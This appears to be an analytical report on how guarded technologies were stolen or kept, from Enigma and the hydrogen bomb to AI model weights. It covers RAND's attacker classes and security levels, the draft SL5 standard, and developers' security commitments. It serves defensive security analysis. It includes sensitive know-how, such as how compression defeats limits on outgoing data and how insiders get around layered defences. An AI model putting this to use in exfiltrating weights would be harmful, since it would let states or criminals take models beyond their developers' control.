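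| A limited set of technical files | Design most of the product | The F-35 |

Stolen technology is generally easier for a thief to use the closer it is to a product that is both finished and easy to copy. A stolen jet engine can power an aircraft, but the thief needs a factory to make a second one. A stolen program can run on any number of suitable computers, and model weights would be similar for a thief with the right chips and software.

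## Which guarded technologies were lost, and which defences held

Lists of espionage cases leave out the technologies that nobody stole. To count how often guarding works, we have to start with technologies that were closely guarded and check what happened to each.

### Choosing the cases

Each row in the table below pairs a guarded technology with a state that wanted it. A pair qualifies, whether or not a theft followed, if the holder gave the technology special protection and there is evidence besides a successful theft that the rival wanted it, such as orders, funding or repeated attempts. The list is still a matter of judgement, because anyone choosing well-known cases already knows how they ended, and famous thefts come to mind more easily than secrets that were kept.

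"Key information" is information that solves a main design problem or, for a cipher or signing key, lets the rival use it. A rival has a "working equivalent" when it has something of its own that does the same job about as well, whether or not theft helped. For a cipher, this means the rival can read the messages. The years run from when the technology first worked or entered service, and most are approximate.

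| Technology | Holder | Rival | Key information obtained? | Route | Years until loss | Working equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror glass | Venice | France | Yes | Hiring | 150 | Yes |
| Enigma cipher machine | Germany | France and Poland | Yes | Insider | 1 | Yes |
| Codebreaking against Germany | Britain and US | Germany | No | None | Not lost in 5 | No |
| Codebreaking against Germany | Britain and US | Soviet Union | Yes | Insider | 2 | Unclear |
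| Implosion bomb | US | Soviet Union | Yes | Insiders | 1 | Yes |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | US | Soviet Union | Disputed | Spies or fallout | 1 to 3, if lost | Yes |
| Navy ciphers | US | Soviet Union | Yes | Insider | More than 10 | Yes |
| Submarine quieting | US | Soviet Union | Yes | Insider and purchase | 7 | Yes |
| Uranium centrifuge | Urenco | Pakistan | Yes | Insider | 4 | Yes |
| W88 warhead | US | China | Disputed | Unknown | 7 or fewer, if lost | Disputed |
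| Jet-engine blade casting | US and Britain | China | None shown | None shown | No known loss in 40 | Disputed |
| F-35 fighter | US | China | Disputed | Network intrusion | 8 | Disputed |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | China | Yes | Hiring | 10 | Not yet |
| Internet root signing key | ICANN | Several states | No | None | Not lost in 16 | No |

Venice forbade its glassmakers to emigrate. In 1665 Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert lured several mirror-makers to Paris anyway, and by 1672 France could make enough mirrors to ban Venetian ones. The root signing key fits the rule least well. States have targeted other signing keys, but there is no public record of an attempt on this one.

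### How little 14 cases can settle

Rivals clearly obtained key information in eight of the 14 pairs, or 57%. Counting the three disputed pairs as losses raises the total to 11, or 79%. Rivals clearly produced working equivalents in seven pairs, and another four are uncertain, which gives between 50% and 79%. The two outcomes don't always go together. The Soviet Union may have built its hydrogen bomb without stealing the design, while China has a good deal of ASML's knowledge but no production machine.

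Even if these cases were a random sample, they would leave the true rate very uncertain. The 95% interval is 29% to 82% with eight losses in 14, and 49% to 95% with 11. Some rows also overlap. The spy John Walker helped the Soviet Union with both the Navy ciphers and submarine quieting, and Allied codebreaking appears twice. Removing the Navy ciphers and the Soviet codebreaking row leaves 12 pairs. Nine of them are losses if the disputed ones count, which is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 95%.

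Some of the apparent successes may be undiscovered losses. Anyone making this table in early 1984 would have listed the Navy's ciphers as safe, although the Soviet Union had been reading them since the late 1960s. Suppose rivals obtain half of all guarded technologies and 30% of those losses are still unknown. Out of 100 technologies, 65 would then appear safe, but rivals would have 15 of those 65.

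### The hydrogen bomb dispute

The first American idea for a hydrogen bomb, the "classical Super", was a tube of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb would heat one end until the deuterium nuclei fused, and the reaction would spread along the tube. In 1950, calculations showed that igniting the fuel would take huge amounts of tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, and that the fuel would probably lose heat faster than fusion produced it. A reactor that makes a kilogram of tritium could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs.

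In 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb. Radiation from an atomic bomb squeezes separate fusion fuel to a very high density, so that the fuel burns before the heat escapes. The United States tested this two-stage design in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955.

Klaus Fuchs, the best-known atomic spy, left Los Alamos in 1946. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) drew on a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. Bethe argued that every important point of the 1946 hydrogen bomb programme had been wrong, so a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have failed in the same way. Teller replied that Fuchs, unlike Bethe, had attended a 1946 conference where radiation implosion was discussed. A letter in Physics Today's *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* traces the idea to a patent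 that Fuchs and John von Neumann filed in May 1946. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Fuchs described the idea to the Soviets in 1948, but only as a way of igniting the classical Super.

Hirsch and Mathews thought the secret might have leaked through fallout. The mix of isotopes in the debris from the 1952 test could have shown that something had compressed the fuel far more than ordinary explosives can. Bethe agreed that a competent team could have worked this out. British scientists did so using debris the Americans had given them from the 1955 Soviet test. But Soviet scientists later said they had failed to get usable samples in 1952.

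A third theory involves an unidentified spy. According to The Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009), Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, took up this theory after meeting Soviet bomb scientists. One of them suggested that espionage unrelated to Fuchs had played a role.

Soviet archives suggest that Soviet scientists invented the two-stage hydrogen bomb independently. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes a January 1954 memo in which Andrei Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich sketched a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end and their earlier layered bomb at the other. The layered bomb had worked in 1953, but ordinary explosives couldn't compress it enough, so using an atomic bomb was a natural next step. Even after the two-stage design worked, Soviet scientists weren't sure that the American bombs used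 the same principle. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Soviet security services would probably have claimed credit for stealing the design if they could have, because that would have discredited Sakharov, who had become a dissident.

This is better evidence than anyone has offered for the unidentified spy, though the archives are incomplete. There was also at least one serious lapse, in January 1953, when the physicist John Wheeler lost a top-secret document about the bomb on a train and nobody ever found it (American Institute of Physics, *How the Nation's Hydrogen Bomb Secrets Disappeared*, 2019).

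### The W88 dispute

The W88 is a compact American warhead for submarine-launched missiles, in service since the late 1980s. In 1995 a man gave American intelligence a secret Chinese document containing design information about the warhead. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him, and nobody has convincingly explained why.

China had a clear motive to get such a design. By the 1980s it feared that its missiles might not survive a first strike, and smaller warheads would let it use mobile launchers, according to the U.S. *Intelligence Community Damage Assessment of China's Acquisition of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Information* (April 1999). The assessment concluded that China had obtained at least basic design information on the W88 by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its work on future weapons. But American analysts didn't know whether China had any blueprints,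 and thought China was more likely to use the information in its own designs than to copy an American one.

A congressional committee made stronger claims the following month, and the Carnegie Endowment (1999) complained that the political dispute had overshadowed the more careful assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *China* quotes President Clinton's assurance that China had "only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years. Clinton was describing deployed weapons, so his statement didn't contradict the finding about stolen information.

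Nobody has established who leaked the W88 design. Investigators focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to China. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling data, and the judge apologised to him for the conditions of his detention. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said information about the warhead had gone to 548 addresses across the government and its contractors.

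### Few people, and fewer who know everything

About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, by early 1945, and historians know of none who told Germany that the Allies were reading Enigma. If none of n people is a spy, the 95% upper limit on each person's chance of being one is roughly 3/n. For Bletchley that is 0.03%, far below the 0.5% that the AI 2027 forecast assumed. But John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypted German messages to the Soviet Union. The danger from a large staff therefore depends heavily on how many might sympathise with the rival or need its money.

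One badly chosen employee compromised Germany's Enigma cipher machine. According to *Treasonous Tides* (Ruder, 2025), a history of espionage against the US Navy, Hans-Thilo Schmidt got a job at the German cipher office because his brother was a friend of its director. Schmidt ran out of money in 1931 and sold the French the Enigma manual and about eight months of settings. Polish mathematicians used this material to work out the machine's wiring.

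Compartmentation makes losing a whole secret less likely, even with the same number of staff. If 100 people each have a 0.5% chance of being compromised and all of them know the whole secret, the chance of losing it is 39%, as before. If the secret has five parts and a separate group of 20 people knows each one, the chance of losing any given part is 9.5%, and the chance of losing all five is 0.095^5, or less than one in 100,000. In practice, somebody has to fit the parts together. If five more people know everything, the chance of losing the whole secret rises to about 2.5%, so it depends much more on the size of that small group than on the size of the whole staff.

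The Soviet handling of two spies in the US Navy gives some evidence that compartmentation, or limiting who knows a secret, works. Nelson Drummond sold documents to Soviet military intelligence, the GRU. When a GRU officer volunteered to the FBI in 1961, one of his first reports concerned a document Drummond had sold, and the FBI identified Drummond the following June. The KGB ran John Walker from 1967 and let only a handful of senior officers know his name, and no defector exposed him in 17 years.

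Walker was less careful. His wife, brother, son and a former colleague all knew about his spying, and his wife reported him in November 1984 after he refused to give her money.

Ciphers were hard to compartmentalise because every ship needed the settings. Walker handled them as part of his job as a communications officer. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* says the Soviet Union could decipher secure US Navy communications from 1967 to 1984, and compares this to Britain's reading of German naval messages. More broadly, a critic whom the U.S. Naval Institute quoted in the 1980s complained that the government classified too many documents and compartmentalised them too little.

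### Hardware that uses a secret without releasing it

Walker could photograph the Navy's cipher keys because they were printed on paper. After his arrest, the National Security Agency developed ways to send keys to machines electronically, so that fewer people saw them. A hardware security module goes further by creating, storing and using a secret key inside a tamper-resistant device. A computer sends the device something to sign and gets back the signature, but never the key.

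ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, holds the root signing key that computers use to check that address records are genuine. It keeps the key in devices that erase it if someone tries to open them, and it locks the devices in safes at two American sites. Seven volunteers from outside ICANN hold credentials for each site, and at least three must take part before a device there will sign anything.

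If each of the seven independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, there would be a 30% chance that at least one was, but only a 0.4% chance that three or more were. A thief would still have to get past the guards and the safes.

As far as anyone knows, the root key has stayed secure since 2010, including through a planned replacement in 2018. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because ICANN needs the key only a few times a year and can keep it offline in between.

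Hardware can also protect a key from copying without protecting it from misuse. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates proving that websites were genuine. DigiNotar kept its keys in security modules, but staff had apparently left the cards that activated them in place. Without needing to steal a key, the intruder had the modules sign more than 500 false certificates, and someone used one to spy on Gmail users in Iran. The certificates became useless once browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar.

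### Isolated networks

Keeping a network off the internet stops intruders from logging in directly from abroad, but people can still carry malware in and data out. In 2008 malware, probably Russian, reached the US military's classified networks on a USB stick, and the Pentagon needed more than a year to clean them. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network, partly using a rewritable CD labelled as music.

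A thief also needs a way to get data out, which is harder than getting software in. Suppose malicious software can hide 100 megabytes on a USB stick that someone carries from the isolated network to an ordinary computer once a week. The thief would have a short weapon design after the first trip. The 65 gigabytes that Su Bin's group claimed to have taken from Boeing would require 650 trips, or more than 12 years. An insider with a large portable drive could take all of it in one trip.

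The F-35 is the most relevant case in the table, but nobody outside the programme can check whether attackers breached its isolated computers. Isolation probably makes remote theft much harder, but a determined state will then look for an insider.

### Deception

A holder can protect a secret by giving a rival false information or a false explanation of what it sees. When the Allies located a convoy by reading Enigma messages, they often sent a reconnaissance plane over it before attacking, so that the Germans would blame the plane. German officers investigated several times whether Enigma was safe, and each time decided that it was. Both the cover stories and German overconfidence helped protect the secret. If Germany had changed its machines when it first became suspicious, the Allies' ability to read Enigma would have become worthless.

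Rivals may also distrust genuine information. From October 1943 to March 1944, Elyesa Bazna, the British ambassador's valet in Turkey, photographed thousands of secret documents and sold them to Germany. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) describes how rival German agencies fought over the material, while Nazi leaders gave little weight to evidence that they were losing the war. Britain was lucky rather than well defended, since the ambassador habitually kept secret papers in his bedroom.

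The classical Super, a bomb design that couldn't work, accidentally misled the Soviets. Fuchs sent Moscow a detailed account of it, and Soviet scientists ran a research programme on it alongside their layered bomb. But his reports also convinced Soviet leaders that the Americans were serious, which led them to set up a second team in 1948 that included Sakharov. A false lead can waste a rival's time but still reveal which problems deserve its best people.

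Planting false documents can also harm the holder, because its own engineers have to know which ones are false. If many people know, a spy among them can tell the rival, but an engineer who hasn't been told may build from a false drawing.

### Prosecution and diplomatic penalties

States caught spying seldom face serious consequences. In a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Bilateral consequences of compromised intelligence operations, 1985-2020*, Taylor (2025) rated how much 174 exposed operations damaged relations between the two countries involved.

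| Damage to relations | Typical recovery time | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | More than five years, often with a change of alliances or war | 0 |
| Critical | Years | 10 |
| Significant | Months | 16 |
| Minor or negligible | Weeks at most | 148 |

Only 15% of the operations did more than minor damage. Most of those involved violence, destruction or spying on a leader's personal communications. Stealing a design normally involves none of these. China was responsible for 53 of the cases in Taylor's files, of which none was critical and three were significant. Two of those three were American indictments of hackers who had stolen commercial secrets.

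The sample is not random, because Taylor could use only publicised cases. Governments often settle such matters quietly, so the typical exposed operation may have had even milder consequences. He left out American and Soviet cases from the Cold War and included only some economic espionage. The ratings are his own judgement. In The Strategist's *Not so risky after all* (2025), he notes that the study doesn't cover other harms, such as lost sources or danger to the people involved.

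The results also can't show that penalties fail to deter, because the cases exclude operations that governments cancelled for fear of punishment. States may already avoid the kinds of spying that would provoke a severe response. But the expected penalty for technology theft looks small. If only half of all operations come to light, the share that do more than minor damage to relations falls from 15% to about 7%, and a leading weapon or industry can be worth far more than a few months of bad relations.

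Prosecution is a greater threat to the agents. Walker received two life terms and his former colleague Jerry Whitworth 365 years. Whitworth had retired early in 1983 to get out of the spy ring, and the next year he wrote anonymously to the FBI asking for immunity. The threat of prison may have helped end his spying, but it hadn't stopped him from spying for years. Herbig found that Americans who began spying after 1990 have usually received shorter sentences than earlier spies.

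Prosecutors can also trade leniency for information. Walker cooperated in return for a lighter sentence for his son, which helped the Navy work out what it had lost. A holder that knows what was stolen can decide which ciphers to replace.

### Secrets that were mainly hard to use

Submarine quieting is the table's clearest case of a secret that was harder to use than to obtain. Machinery fixed directly to a submarine's hull sends steady tones into the water. In 1961 the US Navy used SOSUS, its network of seabed microphones, to track one of its own missile submarines across the Atlantic. The Navy's Thresher class, which entered service that year, had its machinery mounted on a platform that kept most of the vibration from reaching the hull.

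Soviet submarines remained loud for much longer. In 1976 American experts were still surprised at how noisy the latest ones were, according to a history hosted by FAS. The first quiet Soviet model, the Victor III, entered service in 1978, and in the mid-1980s the Akula was nearly as quiet as American submarines.

Ruder argues that the Soviets deciphered messages with Walker's help, learned from them how easily the Americans could track Soviet submarines, and began a crash programme in 1968 to make the submarines quieter. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, also credited Walker's spying with significant Soviet gains in naval warfare, according to USNI News (2014). The Navy's chief was more cautious and said only that Walker had perhaps contributed. If Ruder's date is right, the Soviets took ten years to build a quiet submarine after they understood the problem.

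Building a quiet submarine took careful manufacturing as well as a good design. The American submarine Gurnard was surprisingly noisy although nothing was wrong with its plans. The FAS history attributes the noise to many small imperfections in suppliers' parts, which the shipyard hadn't checked well enough. The US Navy fixed this with strict and expensive quality control. The Soviet navy had less power over its shipyards, which belonged to separate ministries. The milling machines from Toshiba came too late for the Victor III.

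Jet-engine blades and lithography machines belong in the same group as submarines. China has pursued both. In 2018 American prosecutors charged the Jiangsu officers with directing hackers for years against companies that made jet-engine parts. The companies may have defended their casting methods well, or the hackers may have found files that could not replace experience. Lithography information did leak, but China still lacks the necessary suppliers and know-how, so ASML's security should not get credit for the delay.

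Protecting the information itself seems to have kept the secret in only two of the table's pairs, Allied codebreaking against Germany and the internet's root key. Either secret would have been easy to exploit. A German officer who learned that the Allies were reading Enigma needed only to change the ciphers, and a thief with the root key could start forging signatures at once. A lack of know-how or suppliers would not stop someone from using such a secret, so its holder has to prevent the first loss or be able to replace what the thief took.

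## Model weights as a target and the levels of protection proposed for them

A developer can't cancel stolen weights the way Microsoft cancelled its stolen signing key, so the protection has to work before the theft.

In some ways weights are easier to guard than other secrets. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), on which much later work builds, points out that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture. The weights can number a trillion, which is too many for anyone to memorise. Many employees need to use a model but few need to read the whole file, so a developer can also give them software that runs the model without handing over the weights.

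Weights are hard to protect because they are in constant use. ICANN can keep the internet's rarely used root key in a safe, but the chips that serve an AI model go through much of the weight file for every word they produce. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how developers load the weights onto rented chips in other companies' data centres and leave them there for as long as the service runs. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, one copy needs at least 11 chips, so a service running on 100,000 chips could hold about 9,000 copies. The developer has to protect all of them, even though it may keep the master files in only a few places.

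### How long it takes to copy a model

Developers seldom publish the size of their best models, so this estimate assumes a round number of one trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 2 terabytes. Copying that much over 30 days requires a steady 0.77 megabytes a second, which is possible on an ordinary home internet connection.

One proposed defence is a hard limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the file has size M and the limit is r, copying it takes at least

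M ÷ r

so a limit of about 13 kilobytes a second would stretch the copying of 2 terabytes to five years. By then the model would probably be obsolete. The defence works because the file is so large.

Compression weakens the limit on outgoing data. A thief may accept a slightly damaged copy and repair it later, which needs far less computing than training a model from scratch. With 16-fold compression, 2 terabytes becomes 125 gigabytes, which can be copied over 30 days at only about 0.05 megabytes a second. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) claim in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that 16-fold to 100-fold compression is possible with little loss. The test they describe in most detail, on a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, works out to about 14-fold. Their highest figure, 160-fold, is a projection for a larger model. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model,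 but a cautious defender would plan for 16-fold compression and so would have to lower the limit from 13 kilobytes a second to 0.8 to keep the five-year delay.

That is about one page of text every four seconds. A closed research cluster might be able to work within that limit, at least if staff read their results inside the cluster, but a public service can't. If ten million users each receive ten pages a day, the service sends out about 300 gigabytes daily. A limit that allows that much traffic would also allow 2 terabytes to leave within a week, so a developer serving the public has to check what is leaving as well as how much.

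Brown and colleagues also tested a defence for use after a theft, a hidden watermark in the weights. They found that it took few resources and was reasonably hard to remove. It would help a developer prove that a model on sale was a copy of its own, provided the developer could examine the weights. It could not examine them if a state used the stolen weights only in its own secret facilities.

### Thefts, leaks and other breaches

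As of December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights (*International AI Safety Report*, 2026). No such theft appears to have come to light in the year since.

Weights have leaked, however. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a model that Mistral had given the customer early. RAND counts the LLaMA leak as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and the Mistral leak as arguably another. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks are not evidence of whether anyone can get past a developer's own defences. They do show that a licence agreement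 gives a file little protection once many people have it.

Other intruders have gained access to AI companies' systems, but none is reported to have taken weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay from mid-2026, lists several cases. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read about its technology. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model the company was releasing only to selected organisations, through access it had given a contractor. They could use the model through its normal interface, which doesn't give users the weights. Anthropic had also accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

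Fireworks AI, a California company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a criminal group first took billing information and credentials. Later that month, intruders broke into a cloud provider that Fireworks used for research and from there reached its development machines, where they accessed datasets and "other AI-related data". Fireworks did not mention weights. Many of the models it runs are open, so there would often have been no secret weights to steal. The second breach still shows how an attacker can reach an AI company through its supplier.

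The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. Suppose five developers have each held weights worth a state's effort to steal for three years, or 15 developer-years in total, without a known theft. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Bletchley Park, that record is compatible with a risk of up to about 20% per developer per year. Even this limit applies only to thefts that become public, and a state that stole weights would probably keep the theft secret.

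### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies, and compiled 38 methods that could help an attacker steal a model's weights. These range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery and taking over the building by military force. The researchers found real examples of the great majority of these methods.

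They also defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
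| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by a leading cyber power | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The classes describe individual operations rather than countries. RAND thinks the top states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A state that badly wanted one company's weights could mount an OC5 operation or make repeated OC4 attempts.

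The experts then rated each of the 38 methods from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class. They judged eight methods probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have thought about those eight. The ratings are a weaker guide to how likely a theft is, because each covers one step, usually against a company with only basic security, and a thief normally has to combine several steps. The experts also disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew about had never become public.

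### RAND's five security levels

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is meant to withstand the attacker class with the same number. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, hardware login keys and encrypted storage. The experts largely agreed on these two levels. The higher levels require much more, and each includes all the measures in the levels below it.

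| Level | Main measures added | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Weights on dedicated machines; staff use them only through software that makes copying hard; several people must approve sensitive access; a programme to detect insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption while the model is running; a ban on personal devices near the machines | 4 |
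| SL5 | A network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone; mathematical proof that key hardware behaves as designed; parts and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers | 8 |

At SL3 the main task is to leave attackers as few ways in as possible, including those who already work for the company. At SL4 a developer stops trusting software for anything critical, because a leading state may know of many flaws that nobody else has found. An attacker could use such a flaw to get around a software limit on outgoing data, so SL4 enforces the limit with a physical device.

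The number of layers matters only if the layers are independent. If an attacker has a 30% chance of beating each layer, the chance of beating two is 9%, four 0.8% and eight less than 0.01%. But if there is also a 5% chance that the attacker recruits an administrator who can bypass every layer, the overall risk stays above 5% however many layers the developer adds. RAND gives the similar example of a forgotten second copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

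SL4 is supposed to stop most standard state operations, but not all. If each operation independently had a 2% chance of succeeding against SL4, and a state mounted ten a year against one developer for three years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 45%.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which would help for the reasons given in the headcount calculation, while others called this unnecessary or impractical. They also argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some called them incredibly useful, and others said they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The supporters may be right about closed research clusters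 and the critics about public services.

A 2024 RAND report concluded that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". It defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, thinks an American AI project would need SL5 only against a very capable rival with its own AI project, such as China.

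### Work towards SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and former government officials. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

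Under the draft, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, it would keep the weights in even more isolated "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. The enclaves would run only code that the developer had tested and digitally signed. A physical device would limit the data leaving an enclave, so that even an intruder who had beaten every other defence couldn't get the weights out over the network. Anyone moving more data than the limit allowed would have to carry it on encrypted drives. The buildings would follow many of the construction rules for rooms where the US government handles its most secret intelligence, and nobody would work near the machines alone.

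This design is for developing and using models inside a company. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model that can automate AI research to be worth more to its developer in the laboratory than as a product. If they are right, a developer could isolate its best model without giving up much revenue. A model that answers the public's questions needs some connection to the internet, and RAND also excluded such models from its requirement for complete isolation.

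The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough and whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites against a state. It also expresses doubt that anyone can yet reliably find hidden attacks in the outside data that developers use for training.

RAND's later paper *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities that would only run finished models, with fixed software, few connections and very limited physical access. It says existing technology is good enough to build them now and recommends them for national security and emergency work. The proposal is consistent with RAND's earlier pessimism about SL5, because a facility that does much less is much easier to secure.

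### Protection inside the chip

Encryption protects stored weights well, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them. Confidential computing tries to protect them during use. The chip and its processor form a closed area that even the data centre's owner can't look into, and the hardware encrypts data passing between them. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the best next step for protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

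According to Jain and colleagues, confidential computing makes a model take roughly 10 to 20% longer to answer, and most services still run without it. It also leaves the weights unencrypted in the chip's memory, where access controls protect them. Thiergart and colleagues write that some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the separate main processor, and that commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to design into a chip, so developers who want them by 2028 have to persuade chipmakers early.

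Ideally, the model would run inside a tamper-resistant case that let out only its answers, like a much larger version of the hardware security module that protects signing keys. RAND recommended developing such a device in 2024. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts and industry leaders to rank possible projects by importance. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, confidential computing fourth, and the sealed module eighth. Deterrence would require much heavier penalties than states caught spying have usually faced. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, but that company has no obvious way to profit from either the module or deterrence.

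### What developers have promised

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most such commitments are voluntary, and few specify how well the company will protect its weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is among the more specific. In the version that took effect in July, the company promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which it introduced in May 2025 against both misuse of its models and theft of the weights. It also recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for any developer whose models could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate the work of large teams of AI researchers. But it says it can't commit to following that recommendation unilaterally. For models that reach the AI research threshold,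 its own commitments include ambitious security research and detailed logging of its AI development, with AI searching the logs for suspicious behaviour.

This is a weaker promise than the company used to make. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would have paused under earlier versions if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company now argues that a pause by one careful developer would let less careful ones set the pace of development. This argument has some merit for risks such as weapons, where the danger may depend on the least protected capable model. It is less convincing for theft, because a rival state can't steal a model that a developer hasn't trained, and a developer that secures its weights reduces the number of models available to steal even if no other developer does the same.

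The ASL-3 security standard also has a significant gap in its coverage of insiders. Anthropic (2026) records that in May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the threats the standard covers. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The standard therefore does not cover the route by which the Soviet Union got the atomic bomb design. The company does have some protection against insiders. In 2024 it planned to require more than one person's approval for access to weights, to make that access temporary, and to plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder who accessed them.

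Less is public about the other leading developers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI requires extra security during development for models in its highest risk category, "Critical", even if it never releases them, but gives little detail about the measures. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* in 2025 that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially helped someone cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, let alone states. Either company may protect its weights better than it has promised.

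*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading developers' security at roughly SL3 in mid-2026, though this is an outside estimate, not an audit result. Some developers exceed that level in places. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic described two SL4 measures, limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that only approved programs could run, although it enforced the traffic limits in its network rather than in dedicated hardware. However, SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, and Anthropic's own standard excludes the most dangerous ones. If the estimate is about right, developers could probably stop most criminals, but their defences weren't built to stop a standard operation by a leading state, let alone a top-priority one.

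### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the hardware they run on with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code as voluntary but its cybersecurity measures as extensive. Companies that sign it decide which attackers they intend to stop, but they must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others they expect to face. For a leading developer that presumably includes states, but the code doesn't set SL4 or SL5 as a minimum. Companies that don't sign must meet the Act's requirement another way.

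California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and to follow what they publish. It sets no minimum standard for that protection. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and use it secretly for years without triggering that duty, so the law will do little to fill the gap in the public record of thefts.

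No equivalent federal requirement existed when California's law took effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration told agencies to work with developers on protecting their technology from hackers and insiders, but made nothing compulsory. Trade secret law gives companies some incentive to secure their weights, because a court will protect a secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to guard it. But ordinary good security can meet that test, and a lawsuit is little use against a foreign state.

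### What stronger security costs

Every level above SL2 makes AI research harder. Researchers who could once open the weights and try an idea must use restricted software, wait for a colleague's approval or get new code tested and signed. Under the draft SL5 standard, a company might be unable to train one model across several sites, because the chips in different buildings would need to exchange far more data than the standard allows. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could carry the updates between buildings once a day.

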